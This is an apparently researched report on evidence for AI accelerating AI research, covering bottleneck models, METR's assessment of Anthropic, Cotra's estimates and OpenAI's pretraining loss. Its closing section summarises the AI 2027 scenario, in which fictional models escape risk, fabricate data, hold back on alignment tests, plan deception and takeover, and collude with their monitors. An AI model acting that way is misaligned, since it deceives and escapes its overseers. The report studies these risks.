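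Even if compute and labour are complements, the limit on the speed of software progress might be high. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a standard formula in which σ is about 0.83. With unlimited superintelligent labour and today's chips, software progress would become about 30 times as fast and then stop accelerating. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights for labour and compute, the same formula implies that the speed would only double. Small differences in σ therefore change the predicted speed-up greatly, and nobody has measured σ well.

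### Tasks that resist automation

If people still did a tenth of the work in AI research, and nothing could go ahead without their part, even infinitely fast AI systems would make research at most ten times as fast. If the human share fell to a hundredth, the limit would rise to a hundred times. How quickly the limit rises depends on how quickly that share shrinks, however cheaply AI does the rest.

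*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a growth model in which better technology makes AI both more efficient and more capable. Greater efficiency yields more AI research from the same chips, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. The tasks are complements, meaning that more work on some can't fully make up for too little on others. A company that gained only in efficiency would therefore have more and more AI labour waiting for the same people to finish their tasks.

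Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects people to remain a bottleneck even when AI can do every task that someone can specify. People would still do the hard-to-specify work between those tasks, such as deciding what to ask for and whether an answer matters. He points to software engineering, where AI now writes almost all the code at many companies. Those companies ship software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off.

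The main theoretical reply is *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (July 2026), by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek. According to Chan and colleagues, it shows that an explosion is possible in principle even if some tasks resist automation, provided that automation of research advances fast enough in both software and hardware. In the paper, "explosion" means that quantities such as automated research labour reach infinity in finite time. The result includes hardware, so it does not show that software alone could produce an explosion. The paper also leaves open the empirical question of how fast automation will advance, and there are no good data on which tasks will resist automation longest.

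### Data, parallel work and training time

Language models learned most of what they know from text that people wrote. According to Chan and colleagues, new internet text will probably not appear fast enough after 2028 to sustain even today's pace of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that are better than they are. In mathematics and programming, developers get around this by having a model attempt a problem, check the answer and learn from the result. This partly works for AI research too, because an agent can change some code and measure whether training goes faster. It works less well in biology, where experiments have to wait for cells to grow.

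Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* predicts that losing the supply of human examples would slow progress by about the same proportion at every stage. If every doubling takes 50 percent longer, each can still be shorter than the one before. In the worked example, all the doublings together would take about 28 months instead of 19. The weak point is the assumption that the slowdown stays constant, because the doublings could stop getting shorter if each generation needed data that took longer to collect than the last.

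Research could also speed up in only some areas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes narrow capabilities, such as optimising AI code against a benchmark, from the broad ones that most economic work requires. A company could make very fast progress on narrow capabilities while progress on broad ones still depended on data from the outside world.

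Another limit is how many researchers can usefully work at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to run about 20 million AI researchers, with a plausible range from two million to 200 million, if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's. Frontier companies now employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate is based on OpenAI's capacity to generate about ten trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day, and on an AI agent using roughly 500,000 tokens to do a day of a researcher's work.

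Such a jump is not unusual in the growth model. Ho and Whitfill object that the model sets no hard limit on parallel work, so with enough researchers it would allow unlimited progress in five minutes. Real researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries have to come before others. *Lossy self-improvement* adds that more agents and compute bring more repetition and wasted effort.

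The economist Philip Trammell proposes a model with such a limit in *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (July 2026). As Ho and Whitfill describe it, the effect of extra research depends on how good the software already is, and research and software quality can't fully substitute for each other. At any given level of software quality, adding many researchers at once therefore speeds up progress only up to a ceiling, which rises as the software improves. If the ceiling rose in proportion to software quality, growth could be exponential at most, however many researchers joined. The model is more realistic than the usual one but harder to estimate, so there is no reliable figure for where the ceiling lies.

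AI researchers could get round part of this limit by thinking faster, which would shorten each step in a sequence but not the training runs. Ord shows that a minimum generation time rules out infinite growth in finite time but still allows growth faster than exponential. Long training runs would therefore mainly delay an explosion, and the earlier estimates suggest they could make it take two or three times as long.

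### Naam's case against an explosion

These obstacles may matter more together than separately. Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that current AI systems are nowhere near overcoming them. Naam, a futurist and novelist who is usually optimistic about technology, expects AI to progress very rapidly compared with almost any other technology. He accepts that it is already superhuman at some narrow tasks and helps to improve itself, but he claims that this feedback is too weak to sustain itself and that even full autonomy would not necessarily change this.

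Naam points out that, according to OpenAI's own data, its systems automate only short stretches of the research process, and that impressive benchmark scores translate into much smaller gains in practice. Returns also diminish in two ways. Each improvement in AI speeds up research by less than the last one did, and each further improvement takes more research to find. Companies have kept up the pace only by spending exponentially more on chips and people, so some of the help from better AI may go into maintaining the current rate of progress, not raising it. If the feedback loop were strong, Naam argues, progress would already be accelerating visibly, and he found no sign of that in September 2026. He estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong just to sustain itself.

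A follow-up post argues that large groups of AI agents are less effective than many people believe. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar conclusion about diminishing returns. They found that AI progress had sped up, but that each unit of it cost more than the last and that ideas in AI research were probably getting harder to find.

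Naam's figure looks high compared with the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, whose model he links to. They ask when AI progress could accelerate without any growth in human labour or compute, and measure capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They estimate that each one-point gain must make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest the increase has been about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. Reaching the threshold would therefore take less than a doubling of this effect, which has been rising. This calculation is also rough, and it relies partly on engineers judging their own productivity.

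Evidence of acceleration has also appeared since Naam wrote. In November METR reported that progress at Anthropic had sped up, mostly because of AI, though Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, thinks the short stretches of automation could lengthen abruptly. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research, like mathematics, rewards persistence, wide reading and answers a computer can check.

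Naam warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake. His case is stronger as a description of 2026 than as a forecast, because better AI would change the strength of the loop.

### AI systems on real research questions

Patel's comparison depends on how much of AI research has checkable answers. AI agents have beaten human experts at improving a fixed score, for instance by training a small model faster. But researchers also have to choose worthwhile hypotheses and recognise when a project has failed, and there is no score for either task.

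In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 received each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 of model use, chips for experiments and access to the web. It could not look up the answers because the papers were not public. Each paper's authors then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

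The agents did all the engineering without human help, and they proposed directions close to those the authors had taken. Both papers still received clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and raised many of the problems the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

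A second run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software around the model, failed in nearly all the same ways. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach, but bias alone is unlikely to explain scores this low. Narayanan took part in the study but leaves its results out of his own argument about bottlenecks, because AI systems might soon overcome these weaknesses.

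Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, and to improve the scaffolds. They want to see how much these changes affect the results.

### Prevent, cap or delay

Only some of these obstacles could prevent acceleration. Diminishing returns would prevent it if r is below 1, even with full automation. A strict need for frontier-scale experiments would have much the same effect, because extra AI researchers would lack the computing power to run them.

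Most of the other obstacles would let progress accelerate for a while and then cap its speed. These include a fixed share of human work, a limit on parallel research, and a moderate need for experiments. Physical limits would eventually do the same, since r has to fall below 1 at some point. The height of the cap matters a great deal. At thirty times today's pace, a year's worth of progress would take about twelve days, which a legislature or a safety team could find as hard to follow as an explosion without a cap.

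Long training runs delay an intelligence explosion without stopping it, and data shortages have the same effect if they slow every step equally. A delay of several months could still help people who had prepared for it.

An obstacle that prevented a software-driven explosion might only delay an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes two feedback loops besides software improvement: AI could improve the design of chips, and then their production. More and better chips would directly ease the shortage of experiments. Forethought thinks progress would very probably accelerate eventually if AI drove all three loops together, but this would take much longer than a software-driven explosion because it depends on factories.

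## How far had it gone by late 2026?

By late 2026, AI wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies, while people still chose the research problems. The best public evidence on whether this had sped up AI progress comes from Anthropic. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. The estimate is uncertain, and Anthropic withheld most of the evidence METR found most useful.

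### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises it in detail. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

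The data covered models that Anthropic had not released. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the assessment dates each one from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, which puts it on the same timeline as the public models. METR worked from Anthropic's records and what its staff said, and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

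The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

METR concludes from the interviews and the other data, as well as the index, that Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. It would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably contributed more in late 2025.

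If the pace has exactly doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. This is a large effect, but people are still closely involved. METR found that AI on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers told METR of "signs of life" that suggested such contributions might come soon.

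Few people had expected a doubling so early. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic's own estimate was at least 1.5 times.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR had the right to disclose any removals. METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material was confidential and could help its competitors move faster.

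The missing evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. These would help most in deciding whether a feedback loop has started. Benchmark scores can show that progress has sped up, but not why. The 80 percent estimate therefore depends mostly on METR's judgement of evidence that nobody outside the two organisations can check. METR adds that much of this evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to interpret it.

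*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding bears directly on the disputes about chips, data and human work, but here too, without the details, an outsider can't tell which bottlenecks METR examined or how closely.

Anthropic's earlier risk report, from August, shows how much redaction can change a reader's impression. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a 1.97-fold speedup in progress from one of the private indicators. The difference matters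 because Anthropic's safety policy treats doubled progress as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the early warning level. METR still agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

METR also disclosed weaknesses in the process. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. These weaknesses don't suggest that the estimate is wrong, but a check by a second team with the same access would make it much more credible.

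### Could something else explain the acceleration?

Anthropic's progress may have jumped once, when it introduced Mythos, a family of models larger than its earlier Opus line, and otherwise continued as before. Mowshowitz thinks this view is defensible from the public models alone. The unreleased models make it much harder to defend, and including them raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

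A mixture of the two fits better. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as the old one, which matches the data quite well. Even a sceptical reading of the graph therefore leaves a substantial acceleration.

A more serious challenge comes from the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who accepts the change in slope but disputes its cause. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, compares Anthropic with OpenAI. OpenAI's scores on the public index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which it trains by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before they answer. Nobody credited AI agents with that change, because agents were not yet good enough. The rate at which Anthropic's scores were rising also roughly doubled, but in late 2025. If AI assistance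 had caused a second speed-up, the best models in the industry should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, and they aren't. Anthropic may instead have got the same gain from large-scale reasoning training as OpenAI, a year later.

METR agrees that other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, but it disagrees about why the faster pace has continued. Its reasons are among the redacted evidence. OpenAI's example at least shows that a company can sustain a doubled pace for some time without much help from AI researchers.

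More data could distinguish between the two explanations. If reasoning training gave Anthropic a one-time speedup, its scores should keep rising at the new rate or more slowly. If AI is speeding up the development of better AI, and returns to research are high enough, the rate should keep increasing. A single change from a slower straight line to a faster one fits both explanations, and one year of scores is too little to show whether the second line is curving upwards.

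### From doubled progress to a tenfold labour speed-up

If METR is right about the cause, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra estimates how much more from the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see its unredacted version.

Cotra starts with effective compute, which combines the compute used in training with how well the software uses it:

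effective compute = compute multiplier × training compute

A compute multiplier is an improvement in algorithms or model design that has the same effect as adding more chips. If a company doubles its training compute and also makes its software twice as efficient, its effective compute rises fourfold. AI assistance speeds up only software progress, because training compute grows no faster than before. Software progress must therefore more than double its pace for overall progress to double.

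Suppose software and training compute each supplied 50 units of progress a year. To double the total from 100 to 200 while training compute still supplies 50, software would have to supply 150, three times as much as before. If software had supplied two thirds of the original progress, it would have to supply 2.5 times as much. Cotra gives 2.5 to 3 as a reasonable range, and widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

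Software progress in turn depends on labour and experiments. Cotra uses a simple Cobb-Douglas model, a standard formula in economics, and gives the two equal importance:

speed of software progress = labour^½ × experiment compute^½

If experiment compute stays the same, the speed of software progress grows with the square root of labour, so four times as much labour makes progress twice as fast and nine times as much makes it three times as fast. This gives Cotra's first estimate, that researchers must work 4 to 9 times as fast with AI as without it.

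This is the speed-up needed when progress first doubles. Sustaining that pace is harder, because a company that discovers things faster also uses up the easy ideas faster. Before AI contributed much, growth in staff and compute offset this and kept progress steady. Hiring has not sped up, so AI has to supply more and more of the extra labour to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months of this, the labour speed-up might now be about tenfold, but could plausibly be much higher or lower.

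Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up in this sense to a bubble in which researchers experience ten days for every day outside. They would think, read, talk and write ten times as fast, but their experiments would take as long as ever. This is different from turning each researcher into a team of ten, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done.

### Which assumption carries the result?

The argument starts with the claim that AI caused most of the acceleration. But if Anthropic's gains came from a better training method, researchers might not be working much faster.

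If AI did cause it, the size of the labour speed-up depends mostly on how well labour can make up for a shortage of experiments. The table shows the speed-up needed to make software progress two to three times as fast, without allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Only the second row is Cotra's. The last two rows use the elasticity of substitution, σ, with equal weights for labour and experiments.

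| Assumption about research | Labour speed-up needed |
|---|---|
| Labour counts for two thirds, experiments for one third | 2.8 to 5.2 |
| Labour and experiments count equally | 4 to 9 |
| Labour counts for one third, experiments for two thirds | 8 to 27 |
| σ = 2.58, so labour replaces experiments easily | 3.2 to 5.8 |
| σ = 0.5, so labour replaces experiments poorly | No finite speed-up is enough |

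The figure of 2.58 is the higher of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. The other is close to zero, which would rule out any gain from labour alone. If METR is right that AI caused most of a doubling, this strongest form of the compute bottleneck looks unlikely, at least at today's pace.

METR's central figures point to the lower end of Cotra's range. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra progress and other software improvements for the rest, AI only has to make software progress about twice as fast. Squaring that gives a labour speed-up of about 4. A speed-up near 10 depends heavily on how quickly ideas have become harder to find since late 2025, which nobody knows well.

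Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 from internal models, surprisingly close to her own figure of 10. The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because people struggle to judge how long their work would have taken without AI. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a survey of Anthropic staff about their use of the company's models and found that it provided little evidence about risk. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

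In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, described in the company's *When AI builds itself*, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts that the speed-up was anywhere near fourfold in Cotra's sense. By that definition, a company with a fourfold speed-up would be equally happy to give up AI if its staff could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Many people who say AI has quadrupled their output probably mean something less demanding, such as four times as much code.

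### How much of the work does AI do?

The AI companies' own figures on automation are easier to interpret than estimates of speed, though they measure something different. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer there was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

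Writing code is only part of research. Chan and colleagues cite a broader measure from Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from 1 percent in March to 26 percent in August.

A share of 26 percent could not produce a tenfold speed-up by itself. If that work took people no time and the rest took as long as before, they would finish everything about 1.35 times as fast. For a tenfold speed-up, the other 74 percent would also have to go more than seven times as fast, with people still closely involved. That may be possible if AI writes the code and runs the experiments while a researcher makes a few decisions. But if Cotra is right, most of the gain comes from work that people and AI do together.

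In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46 percent of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Their success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

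These results are much less impressive than benchmark scores. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that AI can complete inside companies with estimates extrapolated from benchmarks. At a success rate of 80 percent, the task length estimated from benchmarks is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The gap grew between June and October. Real tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, which come with clear instructions and an automatic way to check the answer.

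Naam's comparison is a strong objection to forecasts that treat benchmark tasks as typical work, but a weaker one to the claim that research has accelerated. A success rate that doubles in seven months is rapid progress, and an agent that fails half the time can still save a lot of work if its results are quick to check. The comparison does make METR's headline estimate a less reliable guide to general ability, because that estimate also covers only well-specified tasks.

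METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning the best models get nearly everything right and further gains hardly show. METR's 20 November update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also finds that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

### Choosing experiments

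If people remain better than AI at deciding which experiments to run, their pace could limit research however quickly AI carries it out. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested this skill by giving Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them so that coding skill could not affect the comparison. *TasteVal* compared the model's results with the best human attempt at each task, from a pool of 24 experts.

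Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best expert attempt on each task. Since December 2025, the efficiency of AI models on this test has doubled about every three months.

It also affects Cotra's calculation, because choosing experiments 2.3 times as efficiently has much the same effect as having 2.3 times as many chips to run them on. If the gain carried over to Anthropic's own research, the labour speed-up needed at first would fall from 4–9 times to about 1.7–3.9 times. AI might then double the pace of progress by wasting fewer experiments, without making researchers anywhere near ten times as fast.

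Anthropic has found similar progress on a smaller decision, choosing the next step in a research session. It asked models what they would have done next in 129 sessions where a researcher had taken an unproductive path. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. It favored Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, in 51 percent of cases, and Mythos Preview, in April 2026, in 64 percent. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, the test shows that models improved but not that they have better judgement than researchers.

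In another Anthropic experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 percent, after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and the scoring method. The solution also did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

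In all these tests, someone had already chosen a problem worth solving. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested on unpublished papers had much more freedom and did badly, partly because they presented weak findings as results. AI may therefore have become better than experts at choosing the next experiment while still being unable to tell whether a project is worthwhile or has failed.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

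OpenAI's pretraining data measure the models more directly. Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better. Unlike scores on most benchmarks, the loss of today's models is not close to its limit. In November, OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. The oldest of these models was GPT-3.5, from 2022.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

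The ratio is so large partly because there was so little progress before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite being almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved a great deal in those years, but mostly through post-training and reasoning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability.

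Something other than AI assistance could explain the break. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then solved the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI also had unused computing capacity, and could apply both the research and the capacity to several large training runs in quick succession. A backlog like this would make the loss fall quickly for a while and then more slowly once OpenAI had caught up.

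The measurement has weaknesses too. OpenAI tested the models on a small sample of text. It also changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into pieces, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the figures correct for this. Ord worries that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, although Mowshowitz doubts that.

Anthropic released its own loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), and its loss has also fallen over time. If more companies publish such curves and they all show a speed-up at about the same time, it would be harder to attribute the speed-up to one company's backlog. Until then, OpenAI's figures are good evidence that its pretraining has improved quickly in 2026, but weak evidence that AI is the reason.

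### Which parts of the loop do these figures measure?

For AI to improve itself, it must help choose, build and test improvements, and the resulting model must be better at producing the next one. The published figures measure separate parts of this loop, mostly at different companies.

| Part of the loop | Most direct public figure |
|---|---|
| Choosing experiments | TasteVal's comparison with human experts |
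| Writing code | Share of Anthropic's new code that Claude writes |
| Completing research tasks | Anthropic's share of work with only high-level supervision; OpenAI's success rate on tasks of two to four hours |
| Improving the pretrained model | OpenAI's and Anthropic's pretraining loss |
| Improving the finished model | METR's estimate from Anthropic's benchmark index |

Nobody has published a measurement of how much AI's work on one model improves the next. METR's 80 percent figure comes closest, but it is a judgement about the whole process. A company could at least use small models to run a like-for-like test, with an older and a newer model each building a successor. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found few studies that had run a like-for-like test.

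There is also no public figure for how many of the ideas that improve frontier models come from AI. An AI system could write nearly all of a company's code while people still supplied every important idea. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report the pace of algorithmic progress and the share of research contributions that AI produces.

The generation time is missing too. Companies know when they start training a model, when their staff begin using it and when it first contributes to its successor, but they don't publish these dates together, so outsiders can't tell whether generations are getting shorter or each one is producing a larger improvement.

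The limits on the self-improvement loop are the hardest part for outsiders to assess, because companies publish little about how they divide their research spending. METR saw some of the evidence on bottlenecks at Anthropic, but the public has seen only METR's conclusion.

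## What would the months of a fast takeoff look like?

The most detailed account of a fast takeoff is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025), a scenario that goes through 2027 month by month and then splits into two endings. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland is a forecaster. They and three co-authors drew on trends in computing and benchmarks, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They meant the scenario as a forecast but hoped it would not come true.

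The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which is three to nine months ahead of its competitors, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain has an AI system that can replace its best programmers by March 2027 and a superintelligence by December, so the takeoff lasts nine months. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought the progress they describe for 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from two or three months to five years.

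### The speed-up at each stage

For most stages, the scenario gives a speed-up, which is how many times faster algorithmic progress is than it would be without AI. This figure includes the time that experiments take, so it is much lower than a labour speed-up in Cotra's sense. It excludes compute, which grows at its usual pace and supplies about half of all progress, so the last column of the table averages the speed-up with 1 to estimate overall progress.

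| Date in the scenario | Leading system | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Approximate speed-up of all AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | 2 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | 2.5 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 | 5.5 |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | 25 | 13 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | 25.5 |

### January to May 2027: few people know

In January, Agent-2 is almost as good as the best human experts at designing and running experiments. It is weaker at research taste, which means deciding what to study and which experiments to run. Its taste matches that of a scientist in the bottom quarter of OpenBrain's staff. Every researcher now manages a team of AI agents. OpenBrain updates Agent-2's weights every day, so its training never finishes and the company avoids most of the long waits between generations that slow progress in other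 models of a takeoff.

In a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to escape, copy itself to other servers and avoid detection, though nobody knows whether it would try. OpenBrain decides not to release it. About 200 employees, 50 government officials and several Chinese spies know what it can do.

OpenBrain briefs the government in February, and officials are most interested in Agent-2's ability to hack. Someone suggests nationalising OpenBrain, but the President follows the advice of technology executives and only adds security requirements. These come too late to stop China from stealing Agent-2's weights. The President responds by authorising cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do no serious damage.

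In March, two breakthroughs lead to Agent-3. One lets the model reason in long strings of numbers, which carry far more information than words but can't be read by people. The other is a training method: one model uses a lot of compute to find good answers, and a new model learns to produce them quickly. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which together match 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times human speed. But algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because experiments and good research ideas are still in short supply.

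The safety team spends April trying to align Agent-3. People need several days to check the work it does in one day. It fabricates data less often as training goes on, but the team cannot tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying. OpenBrain's leaders believe their methods work well enough and expect anyone who disagrees to prove that they don't.

By May, the President has seen an early version of Agent-3. He and his advisers agree that human-level AI is close but disagree about what that means. Most academics, journalists and officials still underestimate how fast AI is improving. Britain's AI safety institute knows nothing about Agent-3. OpenBrain promised to share models with the institute before deployment, but it doesn't count internal use as deployment.

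### June to September: researchers watch the screens

In June, most of OpenBrain's staff "can't usefully contribute anymore". Some don't realise this and slow their AI teams down by micromanaging them. Others just sit "watching performance crawl up, and up, and up". The best researchers still help with planning and research taste, but the AI systems often reply to their ideas by saying they tested them three weeks ago and they did not work. These researchers wake up each morning to another week's worth of progress. They work in shifts around the clock to keep up, knowing that these are the last months in which their work will matter.

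Research would slow by half if all the people left. At a tenfold speed-up, the company would still depend on a few human experts, though they would spend most of their time trying to follow what the AI systems had done. They could object to a decision, but often only after the work had moved on.

The public gets its first close look in July, when competitors begin to catch up and OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper model that is still better than a typical OpenBrain employee. Companies almost stop hiring new programmers. One in ten Americans considers an AI a close friend, but only 25 percent approve of OpenBrain, while 60 percent disapprove. Outside testers receive Agent-3-mini only a week before its release and find that a modified version could help amateurs make biological weapons.

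By August, the White House understands that AI systems are doing most of the research. Officials prepare to seize other companies' data centres for OpenBrain and ask for plans to attack data centres in China. A much smaller group considers what to do if an AI system escapes human control. Diplomats discuss an arms control treaty, but the government prefers to extend its lead and ignores China's overtures.

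Agent-4 arrives in September. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about fifty times human thinking speed, so each copy does about a year's work in a week. Together they are equivalent to 15 million researchers working at human speed, close to the 20 million AI researchers that Chan and colleagues think OpenAI's chips could run. The people at OpenBrain can barely follow the work, and now have about as much insight into it as a board of directors has into a company's daily business.

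Agent-4 is also misaligned. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks, but rewarded honesty only where someone could check it. Agent-3, which monitors it, notices that Agent-4 does some alignment tasks better when researchers add random noise to its network, as if it had been holding back. Other tests suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover. None of this is conclusive. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4, but DeepCent is only two months behind.

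### The vote that separates the endings

In October, someone leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the public hears of Agent-4 for the first time. Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign leaders demand a pause. The government sets up a committee of company executives and officials to oversee OpenBrain. The committee must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 inside the company.

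The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, a difference of two people's votes. The committee has the same inconclusive evidence in both endings, and the argument for continuing is that a pause would give away the American lead.

In the race ending, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests instead of following OpenBrain's instructions. The systems that monitor Agent-5 are either too weak to understand it or working with it. By December, Agent-5 is advising members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders, most of whom talk to it for hours every day. The economy is growing quickly, and people are very optimistic over the holidays. In hindsight, December was probably the last month when people could have kept control.

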